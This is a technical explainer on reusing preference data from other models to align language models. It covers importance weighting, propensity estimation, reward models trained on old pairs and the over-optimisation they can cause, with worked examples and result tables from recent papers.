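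In the four-response example, an A–B pair has a weight of 1/9, a C–D pair 133 and a D–D pair 1,600. The mean squared weight of a pair is the square of the mean squared weight of a single response, 17.15² or about 294. A thousand logged pairs therefore have an effective sample size of about 3, compared with 58 for a thousand logged responses.

That example treats each response as a single token. The weight of a real response is itself a product, with one ratio per token. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, give the rule for the simplest case: if the ratios are independent and equally variable, the mean squared weight of the sequence is the mean squared ratio of one step raised to the number of steps. With a mean squared ratio of 1.05 per token, a 200-token response has

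$$1.05^{200} \approx 17{,}000$$

UltraFeedback's 255,864 responses would then be equivalent to about 15 effective responses. One effective pair would require about 300 million pairs, which is more than any existing dataset contains.

A ratio of 1.05 is a mild mismatch. If the log-ratios are normally distributed, the source model assigns its own text only about 0.024 more log-probability per token than the target does. If that gap were 0.1, the 200-token figure would be about $10^{17}$. These numbers only show the scale of the problem, because real ratios aren't independent, and two models may agree on most tokens and differ sharply on a few.

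### Whole responses or single tokens

Weighting each token by its own ratio, and ignoring the ratios of earlier tokens, keeps the weights moderate but biases the result. Suppose the source model opens with "Yes" 90% of the time and "No" 10% of the time, the target does the reverse, and the two write identically after either opening. Every later token then has a ratio of 1, so token-level weighting leaves the text that follows "No" at a tenth of the data, although it makes up nine tenths of what the target writes. Weighting whole responses would correctly count each "No" response nine times and each "Yes" response one ninth of a time.

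Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that many developers use for RLHF, accepts this bias. It updates the policy several times on each batch of samples, and corrects for the policy's drift in the meantime with the current token's ratio alone. Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, restores the missing factor, which is the product of the ratios of all earlier tokens, and raises it to an exponent between 0 and 1. An exponent of 0 gives PPO and an exponent of 1 gives the full correction. Siboni compared them on sequences of six tokens from a four-token vocabulary, a setting small enough to compute every quantity exactly:

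| Exponent on the earlier tokens' ratio | Mean squared error | Agreement with the true gradient (1 is perfect) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (PPO) | 0.296 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.53 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.296 | 0.81 | 70% |
| 1 (full correction) | 2.90 | 1 | About 25% |

PPO's average update pointed in largely the wrong direction, and more data would not have fixed that. The full correction pointed in the right direction on average, but its error on a single sample was ten times PPO's, even with six tokens. Using a small exponent in the correction gave a better average direction than PPO and a smaller error per sample. When training on scheduling problems, correcting briefly at the start helped if each batch was reused heavily, but correcting throughout made no difference or did harm.

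Researchers have applied both token-level and whole-response weights to text from other models, though not to preference pairs. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) applies token-level ratios to solutions written by a stronger model. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whole-response weights in supervised fine-tuning. Token-level weights fit preference pairs less naturally, because the judge labels the whole response and the DPO loss is not a sum over tokens.

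### Reweighting a reward model as the policy changes

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to put importance weights on preference pairs. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model learns from pairs that the target model generated before reinforcement learning began, so its scores become less reliable as training changes the policy.

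They argue that more pairs from the same source don't solve this if the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces human judgement exactly. For example, suppose a reward model can learn only whether longer or shorter answers are better, but people prefer longer answers up to 300 words and shorter ones beyond that. If the source model mostly writes 100 to 300 words, the best fit to its pairs is "longer is better", and more pairs would only reinforce that conclusion. If the current policy writes 300 to 500 words, the best fit for its responses is "shorter is better".

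In general, let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters with the lowest expected loss on the source's pairs and $\theta^*$ those with the lowest loss on pairs from the current policy $\pi_i$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta^*)$$

Ordinary training converges to $\theta^\circ$ as the data grows, so it is an inconsistent estimator of $\theta^*$. The policy then learns from the wrong rewards, and training may not find the best policy even with unlimited data.

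A reward model flexible enough to represent human judgement exactly wouldn't need weights, because with enough data it would learn the right scores for everything the source model sometimes writes. So the case for weighting depends on how badly misspecified large reward models are, which is hard to measure.

The remedy multiplies each pair's loss by its importance weight:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{source pairs}}\Big[w(x,y_w,y_l)\,\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

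In the length example, the few source pairs with more than 300 words would count heavily and could reverse the reward model's conclusion. Ackermann and colleagues prove that if no weight exceeds $W$ and no pair's loss exceeds $C_l$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the fitted parameters $\tilde\theta$ satisfy

$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\tilde\theta) - \mathcal{L}^{\pi_i}(\theta^*) \le 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C_l\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

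Here $N$ is the number of pairs and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the reward model can fit random noise. Both terms shrink to zero as $N$ grows, so the weighted estimate is consistent. But $W$ multiplies both terms, and the second shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, so offsetting a weight limit of $W$ takes $W^2$ times as many pairs. In the four-response example, $W$ is 1,600, so it takes 2.56 million times as many. For long texts, the bound is almost uninformative unless the developer keeps the weights small.

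The full procedure works in rounds. The developer trains a reward model, runs PPO for 100,000 samples, recomputes the weights for the new policy, and retrains the reward model on the same pairs, without new labels, before running PPO again. Each round also moves the KL penalty's anchor, so the penalty is based on divergence from the policy at the end of the previous round rather than from the original reference model.

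To test it, the researchers generated roughly 278,000 pairs with each starting model. A larger "gold" reward model, used in place of human judgement, labelled the pairs and later evaluated the trained policies. The table gives win rates in percent against each dataset's reference responses. For Pythia 6.9B, the PPO column shows results from a closely related algorithm.

| Target model and task | DPO | PPO | Two rounds | Three rounds |
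|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The three-round method beat PPO in every row. On summaries, both methods used 300,000 policy samples, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for the three-round method, and the other rows are single runs. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model as labeller and judge, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% with three rounds. Retraining the reward models only raised the total running time from 549 to 653 minutes.

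### How much the weights contributed

These are large gains, but the weights probably account for little of them. To limit variance, Ackermann and colleagues flattened each weight by raising it to the power 0.001. A pair that is $e^{100}$ times as likely under the current policy as under the source then gets a weight of

$$\left(e^{100}\right)^{0.001} = e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$$

The main runs also replaced the source's probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% source and 10% current policy, so the ratio can't exceed 10 and the flattened weight can't exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A pair that is $e^{100}$ times less likely under the current policy than under the source still gets a weight of 0.905. The reward model therefore learned from pairs with nearly equal weights. The researchers say the exponent roughly gives the geometric mean of the per-token ratios, but for a pair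 of 106-token responses, the longest in their chat data, that would take an exponent of 1/212, almost five times as large.

A set of single runs with Pythia 1B on summaries separates some of the ingredients:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the optimiser and value estimates | 60.0% |
| PPO, moving the KL anchor | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

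Moving only the anchor and keeping the original reward model gained 7.9 points, compared with 9 for two rounds. The 1.1-point difference is well within the variation between runs. Three rounds scored 4.2 points higher than the anchor-only run, which is more suggestive, but this comparison uses only one run of each.

Even that difference may not come from the weights. Retraining produces a new reward model with somewhat different quirks, and a policy that has learned to exploit the old one's quirks may benefit from the change. Retraining with all weights set to 1 and everything else unchanged would test this, but the ablations don't include that run. There is also no sign that larger exponents, which make the weighting stronger, work better. Two-round win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% for exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03.

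A toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a deliberately tiny reward model provides better evidence for the principle. The researchers used the raw weights, and three rounds brought the policy close to the optimum while PPO stagnated. Weighting seems to work when the ratios are manageable, which they seldom are for whole texts.

In all of these experiments, an earlier version of the target model also wrote every pair. This is the easiest kind of source because its exact probabilities were available. Ackermann and colleagues list the need for these probabilities as a limitation and leave preference data from other policies as an open question.

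### Using the target model's probability alone

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) avoids the source's probabilities altogether. Weighted preference optimization (WPO) multiplies each pair's DPO loss by how likely the two responses are under the current target model. To keep long responses from vanishing, it uses a length-normalised probability:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

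A pair's weight is the product of two factors, one for each response, and each factor is one divided by that response's perplexity. If the chosen response has a perplexity of 2 and the rejected one a perplexity of 5, the pair's weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The derivation supposes that the target model generates pairs at random and the developer keeps only those already in the dataset, which have labels. Each stored pair would then appear in proportion to its probability under the target model, so weighting by that probability imitates on-policy training. But the dataset mostly contains what the source model tended to write. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the method corrects the mismatch only if the source model was equally likely to write every text, a condition no useful model meets.

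The four-response example shows how far the correction gets. The middle columns give each response's share of the training signal.

| Weights | A | B | C | D | What 1,000 pairs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% | 1,000 |
| Target's probability, as in WPO | 40% | 40% | 18% | 3% | About 680 |
| Importance weights | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | About 3 |

WPO shifts the data partway toward the target's own responses and reduces the effective sample size by only a third. D, the best response, is still rare after reweighting. If the source and the target were the same model, there would be no mismatch to correct and every importance weight would be 1, but WPO would still favour the most typical responses.

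Zhou and colleagues' WPO outperformed DPO on UltraFeedback pairs written by other models, though on-policy data still did better. Most of the gain came from weighting the rejected response. This fits the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of a response that the target model is already very unlikely to write shifts probability to its most likely responses. WPO gives such a rejected response a low weight, so the method may work mainly by weakening harmful updates.

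Ackermann and colleagues describe WPO as consistently better than DPO, but their results are mixed. WPO scored 1.0 to 3.3 points higher in three of the four summary experiments, but 0.3 lower in the fourth and 1.5 and 3.1 lower on chat. The responses there came from the target model's own starting version, so there was less mismatch for WPO to correct than in its original tests.

*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) takes a similar approach in reinforcement learning. Its method uses the current policy's likelihood to decide which updates to hold back, without the older policy's probabilities. The samples come from a recent version of the same policy, which is a much easier case than old preference data.

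### Using the reference model as the denominator

A method from June 2025 looks more like a proper correction. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, multiply each pair's DPO loss by

$$w = \min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\ \epsilon\right)$$

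where $\epsilon$ is an upper limit. (The published formula has a maximum in place of the minimum, but the text describes a cap.) If the reference model wrote the pairs and the limit is never reached, this gives an unbiased estimate of the loss on the target model's own pairs.

The weights are meant to limit over-optimisation, in which further training makes the model worse. DPO's built-in penalty behaves like a KL penalty only while the target model is close to the reference model, and it weakens as the target moves away. The weights restore the correct gradient for the KL penalty. The derivation holds each weight constant during an update. If the gradient also passed through the weights, training could lower the loss just by making the logged pairs improbable. This is a form of the propensity overfitting that *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) describes in logged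 bandits.

In experiments with Llama 3.2 3B on summaries, DPO and several variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined when the KL penalty was weak. The weighted version kept improving or stayed level. The best limit on the weights was about 2.7, very low compared with the raw ratios of long texts. On other data the differences were smaller:

| Method | Helpful and harmless data, GPT-4 as judge | UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval 2 | UltraFeedback, MT-Bench (out of 10) |
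|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with a chi-squared penalty | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| Importance-weighted DPO | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the average weight falls during training, and they compare the effect to early stopping. The weight falls because DPO often makes both responses in a pair less likely. If each response loses 10 units of log-probability, the pair's weight drops by a factor of $e^{-20}$, to about two billionths of its earlier value, and the pair then has almost no influence on the model.

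The reference model did not write the responses in UltraFeedback or in the helpfulness and harmlessness data, so the weights don't correct for the mismatch between those responses and the target model. The target and reference models are identical at the start of training, so every pair has a weight of 1, whichever model wrote its responses. After that, the weights reflect only how far the target has moved from the reference. For the helpfulness and harmlessness data, the researchers first fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses, which brings it closer to the source but doesn't make it the same model. A developer with old pairs might still want to use the weights to restrain DPO.

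### When another model wrote the pairs

The first obstacle to reweighting pairs from other developers' models is getting the propensities. A team that kept its old checkpoint can run the stored responses through it to compute their probabilities. Teams can do the same with an open model if the dataset records the exact version and prompt format. Companies with closed models generally don't let customers score arbitrary text, so outsiders can't recover the propensity of an old GPT-4 answer.

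Many datasets also mix several sources. The right propensity is then the average of the source models' probabilities, weighted by how much each contributed:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y\mid x) = \sum_j a_j\,\pi_j(y\mid x)$$

Mixing responses from several source models can reduce extreme weights. Suppose half the responses come from the source model in the four-response example and half from a second model that writes D 59% of the time. The mixture writes D 30% of the time, so D's weight is 0.40 / 0.30, or 1.3, whichever model wrote the logged copy. Using only the first model's propensity for its own copies would give them a weight of 40. But calculating the mixture's propensity requires every source model's probability for every response. UltraFeedback would take over four million scorings (17 × 255,864), and some of its models are closed. If each prompt goes to several different models, as in UltraFeedback,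 the two responses in a pair aren't independent draws from the mixture, so the pair's propensity has to be averaged over the possible pairs of models.

Developers can't compute token-level ratios when the two models use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. One model may split "unhappiness" into two tokens and the other into four, so their tokens don't match. Developers can still compute a ratio for the whole text, provided both models assign a probability to the same characters and the same ending. This ratio is approximate, because a model could produce the same text through several token sequences, and developers usually count only one.

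Sampling settings can greatly change a response's probability. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 0.78. For a response that picks such a token 200 times, the recorded model's probability without the temperature adjustment would be too low by a factor of about $10^{23}$. Ackermann and colleagues can assume that the ratio exists because unmodified language models give every text some probability. Top-p sampling violates this assumption because it discards the least likely tokens at each step, and any response containing a discarded token at that point has a propensity of zero. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues stress that a zero probability at a single step is enough to make the ratio for the whole sequence undefined.

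Selection also changes the propensities. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With $n = 4$ and perfect scoring, the source model in the example would deliver D 3.9% of the time instead of 1%, since $1 - 0.99^4 = 0.039$. D's correct weight is then about 10, but a developer who didn't know about the selection would use 40. This is one of the easier problems to fix. If scores are continuous and a response beats a fraction $F$ of the source's other responses, selection multiplies its probability by $nF^{n-1}$. The developer can estimate $F$ from the discarded samples if they were saved.

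For some datasets, importance weighting would be a mistake even with perfect propensities. In the Olmo 3 pairs, the larger Qwen model's response is always labeled as chosen. The label depends on which model wrote the response, so the earlier argument that the label cancels doesn't hold. Weighting would make both the chosen and rejected responses resemble the target's own. On average, this would remove the difference between the two Qwen models' responses, which is the useful signal in these pairs, and leave the target with nothing to learn.

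### Estimating the missing propensities

When logged actions come from a short list, a developer can estimate missing propensities by training a model to predict the logged action, as in *Constructing Effective Personalized Policies Using Counterfactual Inference from Biased Data Sets* (2016). For text, the developer can fine-tune a language model on the stored responses and use its probabilities as the estimates.

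Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose exactly that for cases where the source is a different model or several models. They also found a way to avoid multiplying two response weights. They estimate how often a judge would prefer the target's response to the *source's*, so only one side of the comparison needs a weight:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[w(y_i^{(1)})\,z_i + w(y_i^{(2)})\,(1-z_i)\big]$$

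Here $z_i$ is 1 if the judge preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. In the four-response example, the mean squared weight is again 17.15 instead of 294. Adding a preference model that compares fresh responses from the target with the logged ones makes the estimate doubly robust. The bias is then proportional to the error in the propensities multiplied by the error in the preference model.

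They checked this on generated film reviews, for which they knew the true answer. When they deliberately made both the propensities and the preference model wrong, the estimate barely improved beyond 800 pairs. Getting either one right made the error much smaller.

They then trained models on real preference data. For Reddit summaries, they estimated the source model with an existing fine-tuned model, which gave wrong propensities because it had been trained on a filtered part of the data. Their method still beat PPO, DPO and seven DPO variants, winning 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons with those variants. For the helpfulness and harmlessness data, the source model was unavailable, so they trained a stand-in. One version of the method did best on held-out prompts, and another, which used a Bradley-Terry preference model, did about as well as DPO.

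That seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing estimated propensities on foreign preference pairs, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The method also samples new responses from the target and judges them with a preference model, which could produce the gains by itself. The theory requires bounded ratios, and the implementation clips them. Small errors also become serious in long texts. If the stand-in's probabilities are 1% too high at every token, its estimate for a 200-token response is too high by a factor of seven.

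Another option is to estimate the ratio directly with a classifier. The developer samples as many responses from the target as there are in the dataset, for the same prompts, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. If $c(x,y)$ is the probability it gives to "the target wrote this", then for an ideal classifier

$$\frac{c(x,y)}{1-c(x,y)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{source}}(y\mid x)}$$

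For D, the classifier should output a probability of 0.40 / 0.41, or 97.6%, which gives odds of 40. This approach needs only text and no new labels, so it handles closed models, mixtures, different tokenizers, unknown sampling settings and selection all at once.

The classifier method works poorly when the two language models are easy to tell apart, as they often are. If the classifier recognises nearly every logged response by its style, it gives them all weights close to zero, and the differences between those weights are mostly noise. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues call this a "density chasm", in which the texts needed to estimate the ratio are rare under both models. A developer could give the classifier only a few features, such as length, format and topic, which keeps the weights moderate but corrects only for those features.

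There appears to be no published test of either classifier-based ratios or full mixture propensities on preference pairs from other models. Advertising research has come closer. *Beyond IPS* (2026) trains a reward model on old logs without recorded propensities, weighting each record by how typical it is of a mixture of candidate policies. A team with an archived checkpoint could test both methods cheaply. It would compute the true ratios for its old pairs and estimate them again with a classifier that sees only the text. It would then train reward models with the true weights, the estimated weights and no weights, and compare them on a few hundred newly labelled pairs from the target.

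## Training a reward model on the old pairs and scoring new responses with it

Reweighting changes how much each old response counts, but the target model still learns only from other models' responses. A developer can instead train a reward model on the old pairs and use it to score new responses from the target model. The target model then learns from its own on-policy responses, although the scores are still based on the old preferences.

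Developers usually start with a copy of the target model. They replace its last layer, which outputs next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number, and train this reward model on the old pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The target model then generates several responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. In iterative DPO, the highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. Developers apply DPO to these new pairs and repeat the process. PPO instead uses the scores as rewards.

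In the four-response example, only about 2% of the old pairs contain D, the best response. If the target writes eight responses to a prompt, at least one is D 98% of the time, so D is no longer scarce in the target's training data. But the reward model still has to rank D correctly after training on the few old pairs that contain it.

### Why this can beat DPO on the same pairs

It isn't obvious why training a reward model should help. Everything it learns about human preferences comes from the old pairs, and scoring new responses with it adds no human judgments. Information theory rules out creating new information by processing old data.

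Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make the puzzle precise. Under the relation behind DPO, a reward function and its best policy imply the same reward gap between any two responses, so they fit the old labels equally well. Finding the best-fitting reward model and then its best policy should therefore lead to the same model as DPO, which searches for the best-fitting policy directly. The proof assumes that both searches succeed completely and that reward models and policies can express the same set of reward functions.

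In practice, scoring new responses with a reward model can work better than running DPO directly on the old pairs. Swamy and colleagues compared the two methods by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with the same starting checkpoint, human-labelled pairs and settings. For the second method, they used the reward model to rank 25 samples per prompt, then ran DPO on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as judge, this beat DPO on the original pairs. It also improved a model already trained with DPO on those pairs, without new human labels.

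They then tested several explanations. Better regularisation can't fully explain the difference, because both methods used the same penalty. The extra samples also didn't seem to help merely by making optimisation easier, since nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate. To check whether reward models are simply better at using varied data, they replaced the original pairs, which came from many different models, with pairs written by the starting checkpoint and labelled by GPT-4o. With these pairs, one round of sampling and scoring from that checkpoint did only about as well as DPO, but adding a round after DPO still helped.

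That last experiment also provides evidence about the value of fresh responses. Training on fresh samples beat DPO when the pairs came from other models, but had no advantage when the pairs were already on-policy. The advantage returned once DPO had moved the model away from the policy that generated the pairs. One would expect this if on-policy responses are useful in themselves, but Swamy and colleagues are sceptical of that explanation because the old pairs still determine the labels. The change of labeller from humans to GPT-4o also makes the comparison less clean.

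Their own explanation is that judging is often easier to learn than generating. In a maze, for example, a learner can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without passing through a wall, but to generate one it must know which way to turn at every junction. If training finds simple reward functions first, the second stage only has to consider policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches through all policies.

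They found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked out its best samples about as well as reward models of the same size, and that much larger ones did no better. They took this as evidence that judging summaries is fairly simple. The result fits the explanation but doesn't show that it causes the gap.

### How much the separate reward model contributes

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) attributes much of the gap between the two methods to the quality of the scorer. It distinguishes an explicit preference model, which is a separate reward model, from an implicit one, which is a DPO-trained policy whose log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ serves as the reward.

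The researchers used single-turn prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and relabelled the pairs with a gold reward model based on Mistral 7B, so that they knew the true preferences. Both scorers started from the same Pythia checkpoint. The researchers then sampled between 2 and 16 new responses per prompt and used each scorer to pick the best and the worst. The explicit model was more accurate at every sample size and came closer to the true preference probabilities on validation pairs.

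The paper describes the training settings as identical, but its appendix lists a learning rate ten times higher for the explicit model than for DPO. This may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

The next table shows the gold reward model's evaluations of the trained 2.8-billion-parameter models. The distillation method in the second row is the researchers' own.

| Method | Wins against the starting model | Wins against the dataset's chosen responses | Average | Training time |
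|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the old pairs | 78.6% | 47.9% | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| Distillation on the old pairs | 82.7% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 84.3% | 61.1% | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

Iterative DPO beat DPO by 9.4 points on average. When the researchers repeated iterative DPO with an implicit scorer and changed nothing else, it averaged 66.8%, only 3.5 points above DPO. In this experiment, the better scorer accounts for about 60% of the gap, and the rest remains with the weaker scorer.

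Distillation tries to capture the scorer's benefit without generating any new responses. The developer trains an explicit model on the old pairs, records its probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response wins, and then trains the target on the same pairs toward the softer label

$$\tilde p = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

Ordinary DPO corresponds to $\alpha = 1$ and treats every label as certain, so it keeps pushing the two responses apart. If $\hat p$ is 0.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the new label is 0.85, and training stops separating the pair once the target model's implied probability reaches 0.85. A narrow or doubtful win therefore changes the target model less than a clear one.

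Zhang and colleagues describe the method as comparable to iterative DPO, with about 42% less training time. Its win rate against the starting model is close to iterative DPO's, but its win rate against the dataset's chosen responses is eight points lower, and on average it closes only half of the gap. On larger models trained on UltraFeedback, distillation raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from DPO's 15.1 to 17.6 for Mistral 7B and from 18.2 to 19.3 for Llama 3 8B. The gains are modest, but the method needs only one extra training run and no sampling, so it is an easy first improvement on plain DPO for a team with old pairs.

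### Why a DPO-trained model is a poor scorer

The two kinds of scorer can differ in accuracy even when they start from the same network and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how flexible each scorer is. In Pythia 1.4B, an explicit model's final layer has about 2,000 parameters, while the layer that produces token probabilities has about 103 million. When they assigned preference labels at random, DPO memorised almost all of them in three passes over the data, while the explicit model stayed near chance, although longer training might have changed that.

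If the equivalence proof's assumption fails in this way, part of the puzzle is explained, because the two methods are searching different sets of reward functions and searching the smaller set may take less data.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to individual tokens. An explicit model computes its score from the network's internal representation $h$ of the whole response. If only the final layer learns, one training step on a pair changes the score of some other response by an amount proportional to

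$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\ h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}\rangle$$

When training raises an explicit reward model's score for the chosen response, it usually also raises the score of a response that means much the same, even if the two share no words, because the model represents them similarly. An implicit reward model's score is a sum of the log-probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of one wording can lower that of a synonym in the same place, because the probabilities of all possible tokens there must sum to one.

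To test this, the researchers trained both kinds of model to prefer four handwritten expressions of agreement over four expressions of disagreement. Both learned the training responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Training had led the implicit models to score other expressions of agreement lower than other expressions of disagreement.

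The differences were smaller on real preference data. The figures here are average accuracies for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
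| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Another mathematics test | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models did better when the wording changed, but implicit ones did better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. If a team keeps the old prompts and changes only the model that generates the responses, the shift is probably closer to a change of wording, which favours an explicit reward model. If the new model will also be used on new subjects, the choice is less clear.

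Razin and colleagues also dispute part of the argument that judging is easier than generating. Swamy and colleagues use that argument to explain why implicit models are less accurate even at ranking held-out pairs, saying that these models have to learn something more complicated. But an implicit model can rank answers correctly without being able to produce them. Its reward depends on the change in a response's probability, so separating right answers from wrong ones by a margin of $\delta$ need not make the right ones more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as they were before training. If a model wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts before training and that factor is 150, it may still write one only about once in 7 million.

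Razin and colleagues confirmed this on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is hard to solve but easy to check. The implicit models identified valid routes in new networks with 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the explicit models' 98.0%, yet never generated a valid route themselves. This is strong evidence that the difficulty of generation does not explain poor ranking. They accept that it may still explain why DPO produces worse policies.

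### When the scores go wrong

So far the separate reward model looks like the better way to use old pairs, but it was trained on the source models' responses and has to score the target model's. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to separate the effect of unfamiliar responses from that of unfamiliar prompts. They took a reward model that judged English summaries and translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

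| What they translated | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses reduced the reward model's performance more than unfamiliar prompts did. The model became less accurate and also overconfident, meaning its confidence exceeded its actual accuracy. When the researchers replaced words at random, overconfidence was worst for mildly altered responses, while heavily garbled text lowered the model's confidence along with its accuracy. A newer model's fluent answers are probably closer to the mild case, where the scores are less likely to show that the reward model is unreliable.

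Translation only roughly approximates a change of author, and the reward model is old. The paraphrases in the study by Razin and colleagues approximate such a change more closely, since GPT-4.1 rewrote responses that other models had written. Explicit reward models lost an average of 8.7 points across the study's paraphrases and translations. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because a strong model can improve a bad answer while rewriting it and make the two responses harder to tell apart.

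Scoring errors also matter more in training than an accuracy figure suggests, because the developer selects the highest-scoring responses. Suppose the true quality of the target's responses is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds independent, normally distributed errors. The table shows the average results of picking the highest-scoring of 25 samples, compared with picking one at random.

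| Standard deviation of the errors | Apparent gain in score | True gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 2.78 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 4.39 | 0.88 |

As the reward model's errors grow, the selected responses score higher but their true quality falls. Training repeats this selection, so the target learns whatever traits the reward model overrates, such as length or a confident tone. The true gain in the table is always positive because the errors there are random. If the errors favour a trait that the target can exaggerate indefinitely, quality can eventually fall below its starting level, which is called over-optimisation.

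When Zhang and colleagues flipped 45% of the preference labels, three rounds of iterative DPO produced a model that beat its own starting version in only 16.8% of comparisons, and each round made it worse. DPO on the same noisy pairs won 52.1%. Choosing responses at random would probably have done less harm, so the reward model's errors on the new responses were presumably systematic. With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO averaged 54.4%, better than DPO's 49.1% but worse than distillation's 59.6%. If the old labels are unreliable, using soft labels on the old responses may be safer than repeatedly selecting among new ones.

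### Which model to build the reward model from

Downloading a reward model that scores well on a public benchmark, instead of training one, can fail badly, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four. They also tested reward models in use, all with the supervised checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B as the target. In one test, the reward model picked the best of 16 responses from the target. In the other, it supplied the rewards for PPO.

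The table shows some of the results. Where two runs used the same kind of model and data, it gives both. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they aren't comparable with each other.

| Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised | Tülu 3 | 60.0, 59.1 | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised | Tülu 3 and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
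| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 and Skywork | 72.9, 71.9 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised | Skywork | 66.7, 65.6 | 50.0, 49.2 | 57.0, 58.5 |

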